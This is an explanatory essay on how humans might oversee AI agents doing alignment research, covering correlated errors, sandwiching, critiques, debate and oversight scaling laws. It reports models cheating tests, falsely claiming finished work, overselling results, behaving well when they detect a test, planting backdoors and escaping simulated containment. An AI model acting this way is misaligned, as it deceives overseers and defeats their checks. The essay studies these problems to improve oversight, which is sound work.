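Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that survive are the kind that people don't see. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but training puts agents under much stronger optimisation pressure to do so. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to check for them. For example, an agent that is testing a model for scheming might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information about a test could leak in ways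 no human reviewer would look for.

Reviewers who have to hurry through many papers will catch a smaller share of the errors, and some arguments about very advanced AI may use concepts or patterns that people cannot follow. Errors in AI research are also likely to be correlated, because many agents share the same parameters, training process and data, while human researchers have had different educations.

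The problem could get worse when agents begin to invent their own measures of success. People devised the measure called "performance gap recovered." If an agent devises the next one and reviewers miss a flaw in it, every later project that tries to raise the score will inherit the flaw.

So far these are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues' examples from existing models are errors that people did catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present bad work as good, but they don't measure how often reviewers are fooled. Measuring that would require research results whose errors someone already knows. Models' answers can also expose human errors, as they did in the physics problems, where specialists had missed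 mistakes in their own work.

### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the idea that a model takes on one of many characters it learned from its training text. If that theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction.

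Suppose, for illustration, that each study gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. Each favourable result is then twice as likely if the model is safe, so ten independent favourable results favour safety by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 0.1%.

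Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, and each gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 either way. The chance of ten favourable results is then:

if the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

if the model is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108

The ratio between them is about 10 to 1, so the same person should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 9%, roughly ninety times as high as before, although none of the ten results has changed.

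The result depends mostly on the last term. The probability that an unsafe model passes ten sound studies is about 1 in 10,000, while the probability that it passes because the shared assumption is false is about 1 in 100. More studies of the same kind hardly help. Five would give a ratio of about 8 to 1, and a thousand would give no more than 10 to 1, because the 10% chance that the assumption is false sets the limit. To exceed that limit, researchers would have to test the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

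The evidence is weaker mainly because the studies share an assumption. If each study depended on a different assumption, each with a separate 10% chance of being false, the ten results would still favour safety by about 395 to 1. How the shared assumption fails also matters. It is dangerous if its failure makes an unsafe model look safe. If its failure instead turned each result into a coin toss, ten favourable results in a row would be unlikely, and the ratio would still be around 500 to 1.

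In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlations to the agents' common training, human reviewers' common biases, and the field's common methods and concepts. Correlations can exist within a larger group of papers even when no two of them seem related. They can also appear suddenly. For instance, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. Safety engineers have diagrams for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which may help with known dependencies. An agent could instead select a few key papers for people to read closely, but their review would then depend on the agent's selection.

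### An assessment of a real model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a safety assessment that has to combine evidence in this way. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four grounds for this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad results, the particular training these models received, and tests of their alignment. On two of these grounds it calls such misalignment "unlikely", and on the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

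The conclusion is stronger than any one piece of evidence behind it, which is reasonable if the pieces are sufficiently independent, but they may share some weaknesses. If models behave well because they recognise a test, the alignment tests become weaker evidence, and so does experience with earlier models insofar as it came from similar tests. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation, along with hidden capabilities and sudden changes as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may be useful but is not much of an independent check, because Claude probably shares much of its training with the models under assessment.

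METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

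The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR both called the risk low but disagreed about why, and there is no set of correct risk assessments to show whose reasons were better. METR had raised a similar issue in its March 2026 review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. There, it disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how well the alignment assessment would detect a problem, partly because the model might have known it was being tested.

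Greater access might have resolved some of these differences, but probably not all. METR saw extensive internal data for its assessment of Anthropic's research pace, but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

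Waiting would not settle the question safely either. If the chance of a catastrophe over some period were 1%, the period would pass without one 99% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if the chance were 10%. A period without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come far too late.

In this case, a more skilled expert was only partly missing. People could still follow the argument and judge what the models could do, but nobody had shown that people could reliably tell a misaligned model of this strength from an aligned one. METR agreed largely because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

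## Whether people can recognise good research they could not have done

A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the model so that someone can grade the result. But people often judge work they couldn't produce. A restaurant critic, for example, doesn't have to be a great chef. If research is like this, human researchers could keep grading an AI system's research after the system becomes better at research than they are, and the lack of experts better than the model would matter much less.

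### Leike's case

Jan Leike calls this principle "evaluation is easier than generation", and much of his plan for automating alignment research depends on it. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers can judge their staff's work in far less time than the work takes; otherwise, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

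His example from research is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of decisions. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes four reviewers about 12 hours in total. He wrote that examples like these don't prove the principle for alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested it. He was less guarded in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he claimed that the principle is true of academic research, "including alignment research". He said the same in 2024 in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

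Leike also argues that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, the field would be in trouble even without AI, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else and every developer would have to find the solution again. This is a good reason to think that researchers can judge each other's work, but a weaker reason to think they can judge the work of something much more capable than they are.

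In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although their scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. They didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

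Leike counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but he thinks it can still go ahead. Some parts of the field have measurable scores. Where models lack research taste, they could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. He also thinks people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. That researcher would then have the job of aligning anything much smarter, as in Leike's 2023 plan. So he relies on human checking only up to about human level, and he expects that many current methods won't work the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing.

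### Less time, but not always less skill

"Easier" could mean that checking takes less time than producing the work, that it takes less skill, or that it remains reliable when someone has optimised the work to pass the check. Leike's examples support these three claims to very different degrees.

The claim about time has the most support. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 project on the weak-to-strong problem. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. The ideas used familiar material, such as consistency checks and information theory, and the researchers also had a score that showed which ones worked. Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes.

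The NeurIPS figures show that 12 hours of reviewing produces some information, but less than Leike suggests, since random decisions would already have given about 65% agreement. He also mentions 94% agreement on papers rated for talks or spotlights. This seems to be the share of all 882 papers on which the two committees agreed about whether to highlight the paper. They agreed on 94.6%, but both highlighted so few papers that picking them at random would have given about 94.1% agreement.

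Checking work can also stop being easier than doing it when the checker isn't allowed to test it. A reviewer who suspects that code contains a trap has to read it before running it. Leike concedes that when code can't be run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The same problem arises for a safety argument that only a risky release could test.

Leike's examples are weaker evidence that checking takes less skill. Football fans can see who is winning from the scoreboard, and shoppers are the best judges of which phone they like. Nutritional supplements seem closer to research. Leike himself says they are often useless or contaminated because buyers can't tell without expensive laboratory equipment.

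John Wentworth gave a counterexample in the discussion of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. A business owner who knows roughly what they want from a contract, but knows no law, relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The owner corresponds to the non-expert overseer and the lawyer to the model. The expert tier would be a business owner who is also an expert in contract law, and Wentworth expects that person to get a much better contract than the other two. He says people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. He had seen it with product designers who can't code, and with people who know nothing about mortgages and depend on a salesman.

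The owner can end up with a bad contract even if the lawyer is honest, because the owner can't recognise a clause that will hurt them later and may not know which of their wishes the lawyer needs to hear about. Still, most businesses manage with contracts of this kind. The example is a reason to expect worse results from unskilled supervision, but it doesn't show how much worse, and a safety assessment can tolerate much less error than an ordinary contract.

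Leike's better argument about skill concerns bugs. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once somebody points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. So a person can judge the work of someone more skilled, as long as somebody finds the flaw and the person can follow the explanation.

### When the work is made to pass the check

Wentworth worried more that people would get something that only looked good to them. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to fail at alignment but to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because it would have optimised its output to impress people. The overseer also may not know what to ask for. Someone who requests a design for a fusion generator probably wants one that can't be turned into a bomb, but may not think to say so.

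Leike accepts that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, a malicious AI system writes training code and secretly manipulates the source of random numbers, which is enough to plant a backdoor in the resulting model. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it. In his 2023 talk, he said that a core difficulty is knowing which alignment proposals people can evaluate, even with help.

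An experiment that Leike described in 2024, using models that are now old, shows that a model's work can become harder to check even when nobody trains the model to please the checker. Researchers trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became less accurate.

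The researchers also tried checkability training. One model was trained to solve problems correctly and convince a small verifier model, another was trained to convince the verifier of wrong solutions, and the verifier was trained to tell them apart. People's accuracy now rose over the rounds of training, and they needed less time, even though only a small model had acted as the checker during training. But the problem-solving model ended up well short of the ability the researchers thought they could have drawn out of it. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, legibility training, for hard-to-verify research. But checkability training relied on known answers, which aren't available for research beyond human skill.

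Current models have some of the habits that Wentworth predicted. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't. These habits mostly appear on larger and harder tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check. The evidence is one user's observations, not a measured rate. The pattern is bad for alignment research, because much of that work is difficult and hard for a program to check.

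Persuasion can also make people's judgements less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream views about COVID-19 judged 63.4% of claims correctly before they talked to a single AI consultant and 55.9% afterwards.

### Critiques

The simplest aid is a written critique from another model, which follows from Leike's point about bugs. In an early OpenAI experiment, people who read model-written critiques of summaries found 50% more flaws than people without help. Leike noted that the task wasn't hard for people and that the model was no better at it than they were.

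A later experiment with computer code gave a less clear result, which Leike called "a resounding 'maybe'". Researchers trained a critic on code into which people had inserted bugs, and it became much better at finding such bugs. They then asked people to judge whether programs were correct without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been noise.

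More recent trials use research papers, but most of them test the critics rather than the people the critics are supposed to help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they missed different ones. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well. A reviewer using such a system would have to work out which of the flagged problems were real.

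Critics have found real errors too. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that their tool found critical errors in papers when authors used it before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They credited the AI reviewers with spotting errors such as a physiologically impossible heart rate and a contradiction about how a device was sealed. An expert can quickly confirm a fault like this once someone points it out, but a complaint that an experiment measures the wrong thing is much harder to confirm.

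A critic may also know the answer but fail to communicate it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it made the question sound partly answered. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgements. Zyskind largely fixed this by building the answer from the model's separate judgement and from checks of the papers it cited, which raised the share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. He could detect the gap only because he knew which questions were open.

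Even an accurate critique may direct a reviewer's attention. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover many issues while also influencing which issues human supervisors notice. A critique that omits the main flaw could therefore leave a reviewer worse off than no critique. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised trial of this problem, in which fifty students will review a paper alone and some will then see AI feedback. The researchers will count the major problems the students find, the false concerns they raise and the sound judgements they abandon.

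### Debate

An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk said physicists often tell him things about quantum gravity that he doesn't really understand, and that he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed the same approach for AI in 2018. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a game between a proposer, who gives an answer and defends it, and a responder, who attacks it. They take turns making arguments, and then a human judge decides whether the debate has established the answer.

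Debate comes with a mathematical guarantee. An answer is correct, in this theory, if

there is an opening argument p₁ such that, for every reply r₁, there is an argument p₂ such that, for every reply r₂, … the judge accepts the answer.

The judge of a debate only has to follow the one line of argument that the debaters chose. This is a little like testing the claim that White can force a win from some position in chess. Checking it directly would mean considering an enormous number of possible games. But if two perfect players play from that position, they play only one game, and any spectator who knows the rules can see who won. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can only do fairly quick calculations could in principle supervise answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if they take an astronomical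 amount of time.

The guarantee assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges a finished debate. Lechner and colleagues point out that even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. They also think AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, and the theory has less to offer in that case.

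Lechner and colleagues then studied what happens if the judge is sometimes wrong. In ordinary online learning, a learner makes a prediction, sees the correct label and improves. If *k* of those labels are wrong, a good learner makes about *k* extra mistakes. In a debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdict. The researchers proved that for any constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. With a judge who is wrong 1% of the time, the system's error rate could stay at a large multiple of 1%, however long the training lasts. This is a worst case, and nobody knows how close real research questions come to it.

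In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, probably in part because they quoted the relevant passages. When the judge could see everything, experiments published in 2024 found little or no benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case. One model wrote a program or tried to solve a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic.

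| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The gains are in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The two small differences, for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair, could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it still became much better at judging a stronger model's solutions. This is fairly direct evidence that checking a solution can take less skill than producing one, at least on puzzles and with the right help.

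Debate helped mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. It worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a clear gain, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis and leave open whether any of this applies to fuzzier subjects.

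Debate has also helped human judges, but the comparison was often with an unusually bad adviser. Carro and colleagues made their single adviser argue for the false answer half the time. An adviser that argues for its own best answer is a harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues compared two simple methods with such an adviser, one of which presented opposing arguments, and neither did better. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a modern frontier model used as this kind of adviser. However, an adviser that gives its own best answer is a poor model of a system that has learned to produce convincing mistakes.

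Using several judges might protect against individual errors. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for any of their human groups. Letting judges discuss their answers was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, though the opposite happened in diverse panels. Weaker AI models were unreliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%.

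Training models on the judge's verdicts is the harder test, since it rewards them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other provided the first evidence that debate training can reduce such exploitation, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

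### Breaking a question into parts

A participant in the discussion of Cotra's proposal suggested that many small judgements might replace one that is too large for anybody, and gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer could consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and never finish. If the buyer had many copies of themselves, one could look at safety in a single neighbourhood and another at prices, while others combined the reports and reached a verdict. Another participant suggested the same approach for Wentworth's contract problem, because an owner who studied the law for a year might do as well as an expert, and enough AI help could have the same effect without the year. Both suggestions depend on the problem dividing into parts that people can manage.

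In Leike's version, recursive reward modelling, people first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as confirming a bug that someone has pointed out. They use it to judge harder tasks, such as checking whether a whole program works, and then train a better assistant on those. He thinks this second level alone would be very useful, because it would include all alignment research whose flaws people can confirm once an assistant has found them. But people have to know which level a task belongs to, and he doesn't know how they could tell. An assistant might recognise that its overseers can't judge a task and realise that it can do whatever it likes.

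One of Bowkis and colleagues' two objections to splitting up alignment research tasks is that some of the parts will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model. A mistake there could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. They concede that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often this is true in alignment research. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since this kind of help did not make people better at detecting deception in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

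Their other objection is that the parts are hard to put back together. In debate, a claim is broken into a chain of deductions, so the conclusion is sound if every step is. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may depend on each other, as with the ten studies that share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain as much of its information as possible. Researchers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer results to combine, but if the original conclusions were wrong, the studies that scored best would lead to the same wrong conclusions.

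A reader raised similar problems in a comment on Leike's 2026 essay, including the many small judgements hidden in work that looks easy to check. Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can correct such errors when they see them. He also thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. For research at human level, he would train models on examples of good judgement collected from alignment researchers. He said it wasn't clear how to go much beyond that, and that the automated researchers would have to work it out.

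## The argument that success with experts present carries over

Leike leaves supervision beyond human level largely to the automated researchers. Cotra addresses the problem more directly in an appendix to her 2021 proposal. She considers what happens once a model is better than everyone at a task, so that no expert can grade the overseers' work. She suggests that methods that worked while experts could check them have a good chance of continuing to work.

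### Why a method might keep working

Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. With some method of oversight, less skilled people reach the judgements that more skilled people would have reached.
2. Nobody used the more skilled people's expertise to build the method or its tools.
3. Similar methods work in several domains, and for overseers at several levels of skill.
4. Nothing that the methods rely on changes when the model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.
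5. The methods should therefore keep working after the model has passed the best people.

Cotra only implied the fourth step, writing that there was "no particular reason to believe" the methods would stop working at that point. She was very unsure about the subject and called all of this a starting assumption.

The intuition behind the argument is easiest to see from the position of an overseer who can't program and is supervising a coding model. Professional engineers will grade the result later, but they play no part in the supervision, so the overseer would see and do the same things if no such engineers existed. On the day the model becomes better than every engineer, the only change for the overseer is that the model is a little better than it was the day before.

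Bowman and colleagues hope for something similar. They would take reliable success in the inner loop on the overseers' first attempt as a sign that the technique may be ready, at least in some important ways, for systems that outperform everyone. The first attempt matters because, with such systems, nobody could score a failed attempt and send the overseers back to try again. A technique that needs three rounds of expert scores to work fails this standard, even if its final version always agrees with the experts.

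Cotra thought researchers could perhaps do most of the work while experts are still available. For the period after that, she suggested giving experts the same help as everyone else to compare the results, waiting to see how things turn out, and looking inside the model.

### Whether such a method exists yet

The argument is only useful if some method works while the experts are still present. John Wentworth predicted with 80% confidence that nobody would find a general method without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that he might be right, but that trying to find one could produce this progress as well as show the need for it. She also thought that people had put too little effort into the problem to know whether it was pretty easy or very hard.

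Wentworth disagreed that the evidence was thin, since business owners have struggled for centuries to supervise their lawyers. He also repeated his worry that if nobody solves the problem, the most impressive demonstrations will come from projects that avoided the hard part. Cotra expected a real success to impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary training on human feedback does.

The experiments since then don't settle the matter. Recchia and colleagues concluded from their null results that it is not trivial to help human judges outperform a model that is already very accurate. Debate did better in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but it clearly helped only one of the three judge models they tested on code. A method that depends this much on the judge doesn't yet meet Cotra's requirement that it work for overseers at several skill levels.

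Elasky and colleagues suggest checking their two conditions before relying on debate: the critic must be better than the judge, and the judge must verify the critic's claims. An experimenter who doesn't know the right answers can still observe whether the judge verifies claims. But measuring whether the critic is better than the judge requires an answer key, so a laboratory could make only half of this check on research that experts cannot grade.

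Cotra later wrote an essay about how naive training methods could lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic.

### How repeated attempts weaken the evidence

Cotra's argument rules out building the experts' knowledge into the method, but some of that knowledge gets in through the outer loop, where researchers keep only the methods that score well. If they try enough methods, a useless one may pass by luck.

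Suppose they try 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Presumably some methods work. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal, estimated that about 19 in 20 bright ideas in machine learning fail. If one oversight method in 20 works and always passes, and the other 19 each have a 5% chance of passing, a method that passes has only about a 51% chance of working.

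Testing in a second domain helps a lot. If luck in one domain is independent of luck in the other, a useless method has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests. The chance that at least one of 20 useless methods passes falls from 64% to about 5%, and a method that passes both tests is about 95% likely to work. This supports Cotra's call for success in several domains. But researchers lose this protection if they revise a method after it fails in the second domain and then test it there again. They may also fit the experts' answers faster than the calculation suggests, because they base revisions on where the last version lost points instead of revising at random.

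Bowman and colleagues showed participants in their trial the correct answers as they went along. As a partial remedy, the researchers expected to let people in later work practise only on a different task from the one being scored.

Yudkowsky also worried about repeated testing. He saw sandwiching as a way to find out whether a system fools people who are easy to fool, using people who are harder to fool as the check. He thought the check could be informative while systems are too weak to fool the second group, provided that the system doesn't anticipate the check and researchers don't run the test too many times. Each time they retry, researchers favour methods that get past the stricter people, and a method can do that by making the system honest or by making it better at fooling them. A system that anticipated the check might behave well only when it thought a capable person was watching.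 The condition that the system doesn't anticipate the check has become harder to meet since 2021, because developers and outside evaluators now have to ask whether a model knew it was being tested.

### Small steps and large gaps

Cotra's claim covers a model that improves from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. An AI system that does alignment research will probably improve further. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows.

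They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give each side an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the overseer's rating in the game is *O* and the other side's is *S*, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. Engels and colleagues had language models play four oversight games and estimated how each side's rating in a game rises with the model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on which answers users prefer. They then calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

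| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group and vote them out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated breakout | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other three figures but hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All four figures fall further for stronger systems.

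These estimates are rough. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines well beyond any gap they had tested. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that has learned to deceive in training may behave differently.

A more capable system is not always harder to oversee, at least if the overseer can use a more capable assistant. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's did. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. In research that Elasky and colleagues cite, larger models produced answers that were harder to critique but also became better critics.

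The Elo formula also shows how Cotra could be right about the small step but wrong about larger ones. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game over a system of the same general ability, and both sides' ratings rise point for point with ability. The overseer then succeeds 91% of the time against an equally able system, 85% against one that is 100 points more able, 76% at 200 points, 64% at 300 and 50% at 400. No single step looks like a failure of the method, and a laboratory that checked only whether the method still worked about as well as last time might never find a reason to stop.

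One response is to close the gap in stages, as in OpenAI's plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. The overseer first checks a model 200 points above it, and that model, if trustworthy, checks one 200 points higher. In the example, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one large step. But if the overseer has no advantage over an equally able system, it succeeds 9% of the time in one step and only 6% in two. Engels and colleagues found more generally that intermediate models help when the game favours the overseer to begin with. They tested only single steps with real models and warn that mistakes at different stages could compound.

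### What changes when no expert is left

A smooth decline would at least let researchers extrapolate. But the method may rely on one of several things that could disappear once a model surpasses the best human experts, and extrapolating would then be unsafe.

Researchers can obey the rule against using expert data in the inner loop and still test a method that depends on experts having already studied the subject. Cotra expected the help for overseers to include models that explain technical terms and that find and summarise relevant papers. When someone without legal training supervises a model on legal questions, lawyers have already written the textbooks, named the concepts and argued about the common mistakes, and the model passes some of this on to the overseer. For research that no person has done, the model would have to invent the explanations, and nobody would have tried them on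 students.

Some arguments may also be impossible for anyone to follow, as Bowkis and colleagues predict for some research on very advanced AI. Theorists of debate already study a milder case, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater's argument is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. In a sandwiching experiment, the experts' answers show how often overseers fall for such arguments. Without experts, an overseer convinced by a sound argument and one fooled by a bad argument would report the same thing.

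One reader of Cotra's proposal raised a related difficulty with moral questions, on which experts may differ from other people in their values as well as their skill. He imagined applying a successful method to the experts themselves and getting a conclusion they found abhorrent. They would have to decide whether to reject it or accept it as better than their own judgement. The same could happen with a safety assessment. When overseers reject a model's conclusion in an ordinary sandwiching experiment, experts can say who was right, but if the overseers are the best people in the field, no one can tell them whether the method or their own judgement has failed.

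Yudkowsky listed other things that might change. The experiment may have used a system that could not model human psychology in detail, or one that developers had optimised only lightly. A powerful system might also change the world around it, so that it faces different situations in use than it did in testing. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in an experiment that its success might depend on, though he didn't think the experiments were useless.

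Cotra acknowledged a particularly serious case, the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves helpfully in training because it knows it has to, then causes harm once it is free to. She said her suggested projects were not designed to uncover this, but she hoped that smaller treacheries would come first and give researchers something to study.

Researchers could make the argument more convincing by explaining why a method works. The LessWrong post *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* notes that a successful sandwiching experiment is usually only one example of a technique working. Researchers who expect the result to generalise should identify which weakness of the overseer the technique makes up for, and argue that it would do so in the same way in real use. The post's example is a model that drafts legislation. An overseer has to read the whole draft, predict its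 effects and judge whether those effects meet the stated goals. An AI assistant could do the reading and predicting, so the result would depend only on how well people make the final judgement.

This kind of explanation also shows where a method offers no protection. According to the same post, spreading the work among people might help if their biases differ, but if they share a bias, the method would somehow have to reward the model for correcting it. In alignment research, people might be left to judge whether an experiment is relevant to a new model, and Bowkis and colleagues think such judgements may be systematically wrong.

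### From exam questions to research

Much of the evidence comes from questions with a few fixed answers. These make an overseer's job easier because someone else has already defined the question and the right answer is always among the options. But a reviewer of alignment research may have to notice a consideration that nobody has mentioned.

Results can change even between two kinds of short question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model could help detect a first model's wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, stronger second models were not clearly better at this than weaker ones (a correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA, where the first model has to produce its own answer, stronger second models were better (0.63). Someone who had tested only on MMLU could have concluded that a checker doesn't need to be stronger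 than the model it checks. The format is probably not the whole explanation, because a set of mathematics problems without answer options showed no clear trend either.

Bowman and colleagues give another reason for caution. Multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so their model had already learned to some extent how to answer them from its training text. They expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model for something quite unlike what it learned to do. New research, unlike answering exam questions, fits that description.

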